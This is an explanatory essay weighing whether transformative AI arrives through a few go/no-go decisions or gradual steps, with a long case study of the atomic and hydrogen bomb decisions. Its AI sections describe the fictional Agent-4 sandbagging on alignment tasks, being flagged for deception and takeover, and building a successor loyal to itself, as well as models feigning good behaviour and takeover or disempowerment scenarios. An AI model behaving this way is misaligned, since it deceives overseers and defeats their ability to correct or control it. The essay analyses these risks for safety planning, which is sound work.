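# Will transformative AI arrive through a few decisions or through many small steps?

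## The question, and how to recognise a deciding moment

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers who expect it disagree about when it will arrive, what dangers it poses, and how it will come about. Some describe go/no-go decisions, in which identifiable people choose at a known time to proceed or stop. Others describe diffuse increments, in which many people take small steps that together produce a large change, though no single step is decisive.

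The difference matters to anyone trying to influence the outcome, because time and political attention are limited. If a handful of decisions settle most of it, they should find out who will make those decisions, get good evidence to them and protect employees who report bad news. If the change comes through thousands of hiring plans, software purchases and budget lines, access to high-level meetings will help little. They should then focus on tax, labour law and the slow process of deciding what to hand over to machines.

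Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares several paths. On one, the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, and the world meets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with institutions much like today's. On another, the turbocharged economy, one sector after another adopts AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Before any intelligence explosion starts, some people get very rich, many lose their jobs and different groups may come to power. The priorities for the first path are preparing to automate safety research and perhaps to slow down together through the critical period, while those for the second are legal frameworks for AI agents and work on keeping power balanced among people. The essay argues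 that planners lean too heavily on the first path, partly because it is easier to visualise. A single vote in a closed room is likewise easier to picture than thousands of purchasing decisions.

### From a training run to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Its training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which it learns from a very large body of data. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next word of a text, over and over. Someone has to commit the computing power beforehand, and that is the first point at which a company could decide not to go ahead. In further training, the developers teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for completing tasks such as writing working code. They can stop here too, or change what they reward. Staff and sometimes outsiders then test the model for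 dangerous abilities and signs of deception, and a bad result gives the company grounds to hold it back.

After testing a model, a company decides whether to deploy it internally and whether to release it. People outside the industry tend to treat these two decisions as one. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Release means giving customers access or letting anyone download the model. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

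Internal deployment matters more because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, which ranges from minor help to full automation. A company that never releases its best model can still use it to build the next one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, shows how easily outsiders could miss this. In it, a company has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. The company counts only release as deployment, so British officials don't know about the stronger models it already uses internally.

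The boundaries between stages are also unclear. One of the scenario's models, Agent-2, trains every day on data that the previous day's version generated, and its developers never intend to stop. If training never ends, nobody has an obvious date for a yes-or-no decision.

### The case that a few choices decide

The branch point of *AI 2027* is the best-known depiction of a concentrated choice. By September 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research, making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes that read the model's internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover, sometimes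 during unrelated work. The researchers write a memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor. The leadership hesitates because a Chinese rival is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial.

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers argue for stopping all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up the American lead. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The fixes fail, and Agent-4 starts designing a successor loyal to itself. In a second ending, the committee votes at the same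 meeting to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's later work, say the scenario ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The committee vote in AI 2027 is weak evidence that a small group will decide how transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote a more hopeful one from the same branching point. A story with two endings needs a branching point, and a committee vote provides a clear one. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they call everything after 2026 much less certain than what comes before. The scenario is more useful for examining the voters' incentives. A summary on the AI 2027 site points out that these company and defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

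"AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument for a decisive point. Engineers normally learn from their failures. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can do this only up to a certain level of capability, because the first serious failure above that level would kill everyone. They therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". He accepts that developers can learn many things from weaker systems, but doubts that they can learn enough, because some of the most important faults, such as a system behaving well in order to deceive its programmers, would appear only once the system was already dangerous.

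Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, took the argument apart in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He ties a critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tried, and asks who might hold it:

- a single AI system;
- a set of systems that are able to coordinate;
- a set that might all seek power within a short time without coordinating;
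- a set that might do so over a long time.

Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. The second case is harder to avoid, since the main thing holding one very capable AI in check may be other very capable AIs. The fourth is already close to change through many small steps. If two systems slip out of control six months apart, people have time to deal with the first system before the second one slips.

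Carlsmith says that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and that getting through it may only lead to another, with a stronger system. Both points weaken the link between a critical try and a decision. A company could go through a critical try during a routine upgrade, without a vote or a memo.

Researchers inside the companies make a different objection. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." If models arrive in many versions, each slightly stronger than the last, developers get many chances to improve their safeguards. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* builds a strategy on this. It proposes giving top priority to safeguards that let a company correct course after building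 or deploying a misaligned model, as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky answers with the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had built so that they could send it new software on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its failing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and Earth lost contact for good. The engineers could repair the lander only while it could still receive their updates. Both sides agree that we can learn something from weaker models, but they disagree about how much of it carries over to models strong enough to interfere with their own correction. We can't determine that from the examples of the bowling alley and the Mars lander.

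### The case that nobody decides

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI models from human feedback, described a slower kind of disaster in a 2019 post called "What failure looks like". In its first half, machine learning makes institutions much better at pursuing goals they can measure, but helps less with goals they cannot. For example, a police force can bring down reported crime without preventing crime. Each system does what its owners asked, but over the years people find it harder to tell the numbers from the things they wanted. They gradually lose the ability to steer society by their own judgement, and there is no particular date on which anyone gives it up.

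*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest mechanism for change through many small steps. It first explains why societies serve people's interests, however imperfectly. People steer societies deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but economies, states and cultures also need people in order to run. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60% of it for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why societies serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

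AI then weakens the dependence, starting with the economy. A firm that hands work and decisions to AI operates faster and at lower cost, and a competitor that insists on close human oversight loses business. Firms and workers who expect this invest less in human skills, which makes it more attractive to replace more people with AI. This need not feel like decline. In the simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

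The state changes for similar reasons. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their people. Automated police and armies also replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, which has long been a check on power. In culture, the spread of harmful ideas used to be limited because a community ruined by a bad idea could no longer spread it. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

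Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthier institutions may not hold the others in place, because fixing a problem in one can worsen a problem in another. Suppose the state supports displaced workers by sharing out AI profits. The workers now depend on the state, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less political influence. Companies meanwhile spend their growing wealth on shaping law and opinion. This drift can continue even if every AI system follows its instructions. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case they cannot secure food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

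The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect small steps, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Their argument depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's slides on the essay give an example in which a language model is the invention and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and reaches its last stage when people adapt more deeply, for instance to software that fits each user. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they chided readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Their thesis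 is about how societies adopt a technology, so one model, weak or strong, should not settle whether it is right.

*AI 2027* has a good reply to the argument from slow diffusion. Hospitals, courts and factories take years to change how they work, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. If the fastest change happens there, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Defenders of the normal view can answer that a company with a brilliant model still has to act on the world through banks, builders and officials, who move at their usual speed. The underlying disagreement is about how much a very capable system could do without them, and the history of electricity does not settle it.

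The natural objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is Carlsmith's point that a slow process gives people longer to notice and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing is not enough, because people would have to respond through governments and public debate that are under the same pressure, and those who resist it lose to those who yield to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a few decisions about training runs or chips could interrupt that progress, then the gradual story also depends on go/no-go decisions.

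Those who expect AI to arrive through many small steps also have a strong objection. Even if the Oversight Committee voted the right way and OpenBrain ended up with a perfectly obedient model, firms would still replace workers with it, and governments would still need their citizens less.

### How acceptable steps add up

A series of small, reasonable decisions can lead to a result that none of the people making them wanted. The economist Alfred Kahn described how this happens in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. In good weather people drove, flew or took the bus, and they relied on the train mainly when bad weather stopped everything else. Bad-weather fares were not enough to sustain the service, so the railway ended it. Residents might gladly have paid something each year to keep a train that ran in all weathers, but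 nobody ever asked them whether they would, and they chose only how to make each trip.

Kahn's travellers were many and had no way to act together, but a single well-informed person may do no better. "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so accepting seems harmless every week. The high settings are agony, though, and if he accepts every offer he ends with ten million dollars that he would give up at once to return to zero. No particular week contains his mistake, even though he knows all the facts and has no competitors.

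Quinn's remedy is to choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it, even though the next step will look as harmless as the last. A single company making all the choices about AI could still drift unless someone also set a stopping point in advance. Setting one would turn what had been just another small step into a go/no-go decision.

Several proposals for AI do something of this kind. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, rather than stopping it. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to make future models more capable. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If a company has to present one before it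 deploys a model, someone has to sign off on the deployment.

### Four tests for a deciding moment

Many ordinary steps look decisive in hindsight. Four tests help to distinguish them from real deciding moments.

1. Was the choice recognised at the time, so that the people involved knew they were making it?
2. Was it held by few, so that a small group could settle it?
3. Was it open to a real "no", one that those people could have said and then carried out?
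4. Was its effect lasting, or did later steps and other people soon undo it?

The Ithaca train fails the first two tests. The travellers did not know they were deciding its future, and there were far too many of them. Any one of them could have chosen not to drive on a sunny day, but that would have changed nothing. A first critical try could fail the first test but fully pass the fourth.

The Oversight Committee passes the first two tests easily, since ten people vote with a leaked memo in front of them. Whether it passes the third is doubtful, because its members stand to lose power, a rival is close behind, and Agent-4 already handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business. The result of the fourth test depends on the vote. A "yes" lasts because Agent-4 goes on to build its successor, but a "no" lasts only until somebody else builds a similar system, unless others refuse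 too. Yudkowsky thinks that in the real world, too, one "yes" can be final but no single "no" can. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that a joint refusal by the powerful only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress stop everywhere.

The committee's trouble with the third test also shows how the two patterns can coexist. Nobody in the scenario votes to make OpenBrain depend on its models. Staff are sceptical at first about taking Agent-3's strategic advice, but relax as its short-term suggestions turn out well. Handing network security to Agent-4 is a natural choice because it is so good at hacking. By the time the ten members meet, because of these small steps, voting "no" would mean giving up much more than it would have a year earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway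 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a general form of this pattern, in which minor disruptions weaken a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Similarly, in the second half of Christiano's post, automated systems spread for years, and then many of them fail together during a crisis.

One large decision can also come first and make room for many small steps. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which the *AI 2027* team now proposes that the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a decade of cautious development. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, who wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

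### Leverage

A choice can pass all four tests and still be a poor place to spend one's effort, because nobody there will listen. Leverage is how much the outcome can be expected to change if someone pushes on a given decision. It is the product of three quantities:

*leverage = chance of changing the decision × immediate effect × surviving share*

The surviving share is the part of a decision's immediate effect that remains after later steps and rivals have made up for it.

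In an invented example, a company plans to put a new model to work on its own research in January, and an adviser has one free month to influence events. She could press the board to postpone for 20 weeks, with a one-in-ten chance of success. But the nearest rival is four weeks behind and will not wait, so only four of the 20 weeks would delay the first use of such a model anywhere. The surviving share is therefore 4/20, or 0.2, and her leverage is 0.1 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.4 weeks of expected delay. Or she could spend the month on a dull technical standard that would make every developer test for two more weeks before internal use. She has an even chance of success, and because the standard would bind rivals too, she puts the surviving share at 0.9. Her leverage is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9 weeks, more than twice what she would get from the more dramatic board vote.

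If the rival is instead 40 weeks behind, the whole postponement survives and the board vote is worth 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 2 weeks. The adviser should then go to the board, even though her chance of persuading it is the same as before.

The gap between competitors therefore matters a great deal. In *AI 2027*, the leader is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, saw that several companies were competing for the lead and wrote a new scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, two American competitors trail the leader by only one month, so a pause by a single company would achieve less.

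Even an agreement that covers everyone weakens over time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments can monitor large stocks of chips much more easily than they can monitor research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the agreement can do more. He still thinks the case for "building the brakes", so that a slowdown is possible if the evidence justifies it, is quite strong.

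Weeks of delay are only a proxy for how well the transition goes, which is what people care about. A week in which researchers find a fault in the model is worth more than one in which they find nothing. The immediate effect can also be negative. Carlsmith worries about restraint that concentrates power or unwisely cedes ground to authoritarian governments. A better chance of achieving such restraint makes the expected result worse.

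Forethought gives two reasons for trying to influence early steps, including small ones. Forecasts about the near future are more reliable, so people can better predict what their effort will do. Later changes will also have more people working on them, and perhaps a great deal of AI labour, while only the people paying attention now can work on the first ones.

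## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1942 to 1952

The atomic bomb is the example people most often give of a technology that a few decisions settled. In the usual account, President Harry Truman chose in the summer of 1945 to use the bomb rather than invade Japan, and in January 1950 he made a second decision that led the United States to build a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful. The records support the account of 1950 better than the account of 1945, although Truman tried to decide as little as he could in 1950.

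### From the go-ahead to the order

Historian Barton Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (1975) begins in October 1941, nearly four years before Hiroshima, when Franklin Roosevelt approved research into whether the United States could build an atomic bomb, and at what cost. In 1942 the army took over the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, and that December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Groves to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could.

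Roosevelt knew he was making these decisions, and he could have refused. But he approved a weapon for use against Germany, and nobody set a later date for deciding whether to use it. By mid-1944 his advisers expected Germany to lose before the bomb was ready, so their plans turned to Japan. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Bernstein, 1995) reports that in September 1944 Groves had the air force form a special group of 1,750 men to practise dropping atomic bombs. In their memoranda, officials wrote "after it is used" and never "if it is used".

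Roosevelt expressed doubts about using the bomb only twice in almost four years, both times in September 1944. At Hyde Park, he and Winston Churchill agreed that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan. A few days later he wondered aloud to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, about a demonstration in America, but Bush forgot the remark when he first wrote up the meeting. Someone misfiled the American copy of the agreement, and Truman's officials did not see its wording until late June 1945.

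The project's cost added to the pressure. It came to nearly $2 billion, which the War Department hid in its budget from most of Congress. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, warned Roosevelt in early 1945 that failure would bring relentless investigation. A secret War Department report predicted that there would be no investigation if the project succeeded.

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the project. Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. By Bernstein's reading of their notes, they took it for granted that America would use the bomb on Japan, and wrote about the Soviet Union and postwar control. But according to the historian Peter Kuznick, Truman later recalled that Stimson had seemed unsure whether the country should ever use the weapon.

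Two committees then worked out the details. The Target Committee wanted cities at least three miles across that the air force had not already burned, and put Kyoto first. The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up to advise on atomic policy, was not asked to consider whether to use the bomb. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested to Stimson that the first target be purely military, perhaps a naval base. Two days later the Interim Committee favoured a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Some members discussed a harmless demonstration at lunch, but dropped the idea because the bomb might fail or the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the area.

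On 25 July 1945 the army's acting chief of staff ordered the air force commander in the Pacific to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four cities after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. The order, printed as the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), therefore covered Nagasaki as well as Hiroshima.

### Whether Truman decided

The idea that Truman made a single decision to use the bomb owes much to a 1947 article in *Harper's* published under Stimson's name. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* that Groves pressed Stimson to publish it and supplied drafts. In the article's version, Truman had to choose between the bomb and an invasion, and he chose the bomb because fewer people would die. Wellerstein contrasts this with the historian J. Samuel Walker's view that planners expected to drop as many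 bombs as necessary and still invade in November. No document from the time shows anyone giving Truman one casualty estimate with the bomb and another without it.

In *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, Bernstein (2005) describes Truman as acting on old assumptions and accepting "bureaucratic momentum". Groves called Truman's role "one of noninterference". Truman's famous handwritten note, "release when ready", approved a press release rather than the bombing, according to Prologue's *'Release When Ready'* (2005).

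Wellerstein has since gone further, arguing in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of his latest book, that the president probably thought Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, Truman learned otherwise on 8 August and had no warning that a second attack was coming. The argument rests partly on a journal entry from the Potsdam conference, which Wellerstein takes at face value, in which Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". In *Q&A*, an interview with William Thomas (2026), Wellerstein added that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order of 25 July. Missing paperwork is weaker evidence than a document would be, and Truman may have written the journal entry to reassure himself. But Wellerstein's reading explains why Truman seemed so shaken afterwards.

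George Elsey, who worked for Truman, said the president could no more have stopped the bomb than a moving train. We Are The Mighty's *How a Truman staffer described the decision to drop the bombs* quotes Elsey but replies that Truman never hid behind bureaucratic inertia and accepted that the decision was his. RealClearHistory's *Truman's Tough But Right Call on Atomic Bomb* (2011) reviews a book by the Cold War historian Wilson Miscamble, who defends the decision on the ground that Truman had no viable alternative. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* appeals to Truman's duty to the men under his command. These are reasons to think Truman was right, but they don't show that he stopped to choose, and if he had no viable alternative, as Miscamble argues, he had little to choose between.

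Bernstein's own work gives a better argument that Truman had a real choice. Bernstein thinks some mix of softer surrender terms, Soviet entry into the war, blockade and continued bombing would probably have ended the war before November. Truman had the authority to try that but did not want to, and Bernstein asks how he could have explained to Americans not using the weapon while the war went on. His commanders did not press him to try it either. Several later called the atomic bombing unnecessary, but Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, finds no good evidence that Eisenhower, Leahy, Nimitz or the others quoted most often opposed it before Hiroshima.

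Two episodes count against Elsey's train comparison. Stimson insisted on removing Kyoto, a city of about a million people, from the target list. Groves objected, but Truman backed Stimson, and the city survived. Then on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop, telling his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids". The bombing would have continued without his order, but the military obeyed it. Truman was still weighing a third attack on 14 August, according to a British telegram described by Unredacted, a blog about declassified documents. But he kept the bomb under presidential control, and nobody has used one in war since.

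The use of the bomb does worst on the first of the four tests. Very few people controlled it, and its effect on two cities was permanent. Truman could have said no, though refusing would have done him serious political harm. But the main question had been settled before he became president, and Horgan (2026), in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, quotes Wellerstein's description of the bombings as the result of "an accumulation of smaller decisions".

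### The calculation that could have ended the project

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat and ignite the neighbouring air, and the fire might spread around the world. This concern could have stopped work on the bomb altogether.

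Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to take a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that they agreed nobody must ever build a bomb unless the theorists firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

The calculation compares two rates. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse, and loses it when fast electrons swerve past nuclei and give off radiation. A fire can sustain itself only if

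*energy gained from fusion ÷ energy lost as radiation > 1*

Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first estimate. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

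This was an early safety case, and in one respect a very good one, because Compton and Oppenheimer agreed beforehand what result would make them stop. They were less clear about how certain they had to be. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such probability, because he thought the physics ruled ignition out. Because the work was secret, the people who checked the calculations were also trying to build the bomb.

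This choice comes closest of any in the project to passing the four tests, but the result meant that Groves never had to stop under the rule, so we don't know whether he would have obeyed it. A decision to stop on these grounds might also have lasted, because nitrogen behaves the same way in Germany and Russia, and any rival who repeated the calculation would have had the same reason to stop.

### What the dissenting scientists tried

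Scientists who objected on moral or political grounds had no calculation to support their case. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried first. On 26 August 1944 he met President Roosevelt and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and seek international control before an arms race began. Roosevelt seemed to agree, and Bohr left happy. Weeks later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea and decided to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets.

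Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he wrote that he asked to leave when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs. He left that December. Security officers had accused him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason, so they never had to consider whether it applied to them. His departure took one physicist from the project, and his influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

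Most of the remaining dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where by early 1945 small groups had begun to question using the bomb, according to a U.S. Army history. On 11 June seven of its scientists, led by James Franck, finished a report to Stimson. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

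On 16 June a panel of four physicists, Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, answered the Franck Report. They considered a demonstration of the bomb and wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer later recalled that the question had not been the main business of a crowded weekend, and admitted that "we didn't know beans about the military situation". Krepon (2011) notes that Stimson and his advisers found the Franck Report's recommendations unpersuasive, and Bernstein doubts that different advice from the panel would have changed anything.

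Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, petitioned Truman directly. The petition, dated 17 July 1945 and signed by about 70 scientists, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Groves held on to it until 1 August, a week after the strike order went out, and Truman probably never saw it.

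None of these efforts changed the plan. Bohr had the best timing and access, but he had only an argument, and Roosevelt could agree with it without committing to anything. Rotblat left the project when losing one physicist no longer mattered much. By the time the Chicago scientists formally made their case, the bomb crews had been training for months.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light ones, chiefly forms of hydrogen. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding more fuel. Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942. His idea, known as the "Super", became urgent after Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

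The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer chaired, and eight of the nine members were present. None would endorse the proposal. They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they saw no military need for it, because America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb.

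Six of the eight advisers wanted an unqualified commitment never to make the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that refusing to make it would set an example of limits on war. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very likely detect a test by another power, even without inspectors.

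They supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report they asked for more fissile material and more effort on battlefield atomic bombs. They also recommended a plant for producing neutrons, which could make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A little tritium boosts an ordinary atomic bomb, and the Super would need a lot of it. The majority asked everyone to understand that the plant was not a step towards the Super, but that understanding could change quickly, and the tritium could then be used for the Super.

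In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, recalls the mood among supporters of the hydrogen bomb. In two years Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and Mao's army had captured Peking. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, argued for building the weapon in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He pointed out that an earlier report to the secretary of war had recommended studying it, and that "all war is horrible". He did not believe the Soviet government would hold back on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it intolerable that the Soviet Union might have such a weapon when the United States did not.

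Much of the disagreement was about what it would mean if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee thought atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Advocates of building the hydrogen bomb were concerned about the fear a Soviet monopoly would create, and about what allies and enemies would conclude from it.

### Deciding without choosing

The commissioners were divided over the hydrogen bomb, and they told Truman in a memorandum, printed in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Truman appointed Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They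 said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

In his announcement that day, Truman said only that he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, as the *New York Review of Books* points out. The *New York Times* reported the next morning that he had ordered the bomb built.

In *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing* (1961), the political scientist Warner Schilling argued that Truman took the smallest step on which his advisers could agree. They disagreed about much more than one bomb, including how far American security should rest on nuclear weapons. Truman ordered work to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, put off the question of producing it in quantity, and asked the State and Defence departments to review the country's wider strategy. This closed off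 as few options as possible and let each side feel that it had not lost. Schilling thought this typical of American government, in which officials often reach agreement by leaving the conflict between their aims unsettled.

The General Advisory Committee had already pointed out that finding out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible would be a substantial step, because only a full test could show whether a design worked. Anyone who wanted to know would have to build a bomb and explode it. Once a test succeeded, the United States could no longer offer to renounce a weapon that neither it nor the Soviet Union knew how to make. In early March 1950 Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, and after that it no longer mattered much what he had decided in January.

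Truman had committed the country to building a hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had assumed, and that the fusion reaction would probably die out. Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using one nuclear explosion to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before it burned. Teller saw that radiation from the first explosion could do the compressing, and they wrote up the design in March. Oppenheimer, who had opposed the Super, found this version "technically sweet", and by June his committee supported it.

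In 1952, a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush proposed that the United States postpone the first full test of a hydrogen bomb and seek an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test one. The test went ahead on 1 November. The device, called Mike, weighed about 80 tons, exploded with the force of roughly ten million tons of TNT and destroyed the Pacific island where it stood.

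### Whether a "no" would have lasted

The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb passes the first test far more clearly than the atomic bomb does. Everyone involved knew there was a decision to make, and President Truman had written advice from both sides. Few people took part, because most of the debate was secret. Truman could have said no, and a committee of eminent physicists was ready to defend that choice. He told his visitors he had no choice, but his reason was a forecast about the Soviet Union, and he could have drawn a different conclusion from it.

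That leaves the fourth test. Soviet physicists were already studying the hydrogen bomb when Andrei Sakharov joined them in 1948. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, nine months after Mike, and tested its first two-stage bomb, the kind Teller and Ulam had invented, in November 1955. If the United States had refused to develop the bomb, and Soviet scientists had kept to the same dates without an American programme to compete with, the world's first two-stage explosion would have come three years later. The Oppenheimer committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have a super bomb within a decade, but they had one in about six years.

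The Soviet dates might have been later if the United States had held back, since each side worked partly from fear of the other. But Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have slowed Stalin. He thought Stalin would have seen it as a trick or as weakness. York thinks the committee was basically right and that waiting would have been safe. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima weapon, and it could have restarted work on the Super at the first sign of a Soviet test. He thinks even a temporary "no" was worth having, because it would have risked little and given both governments time to talk.

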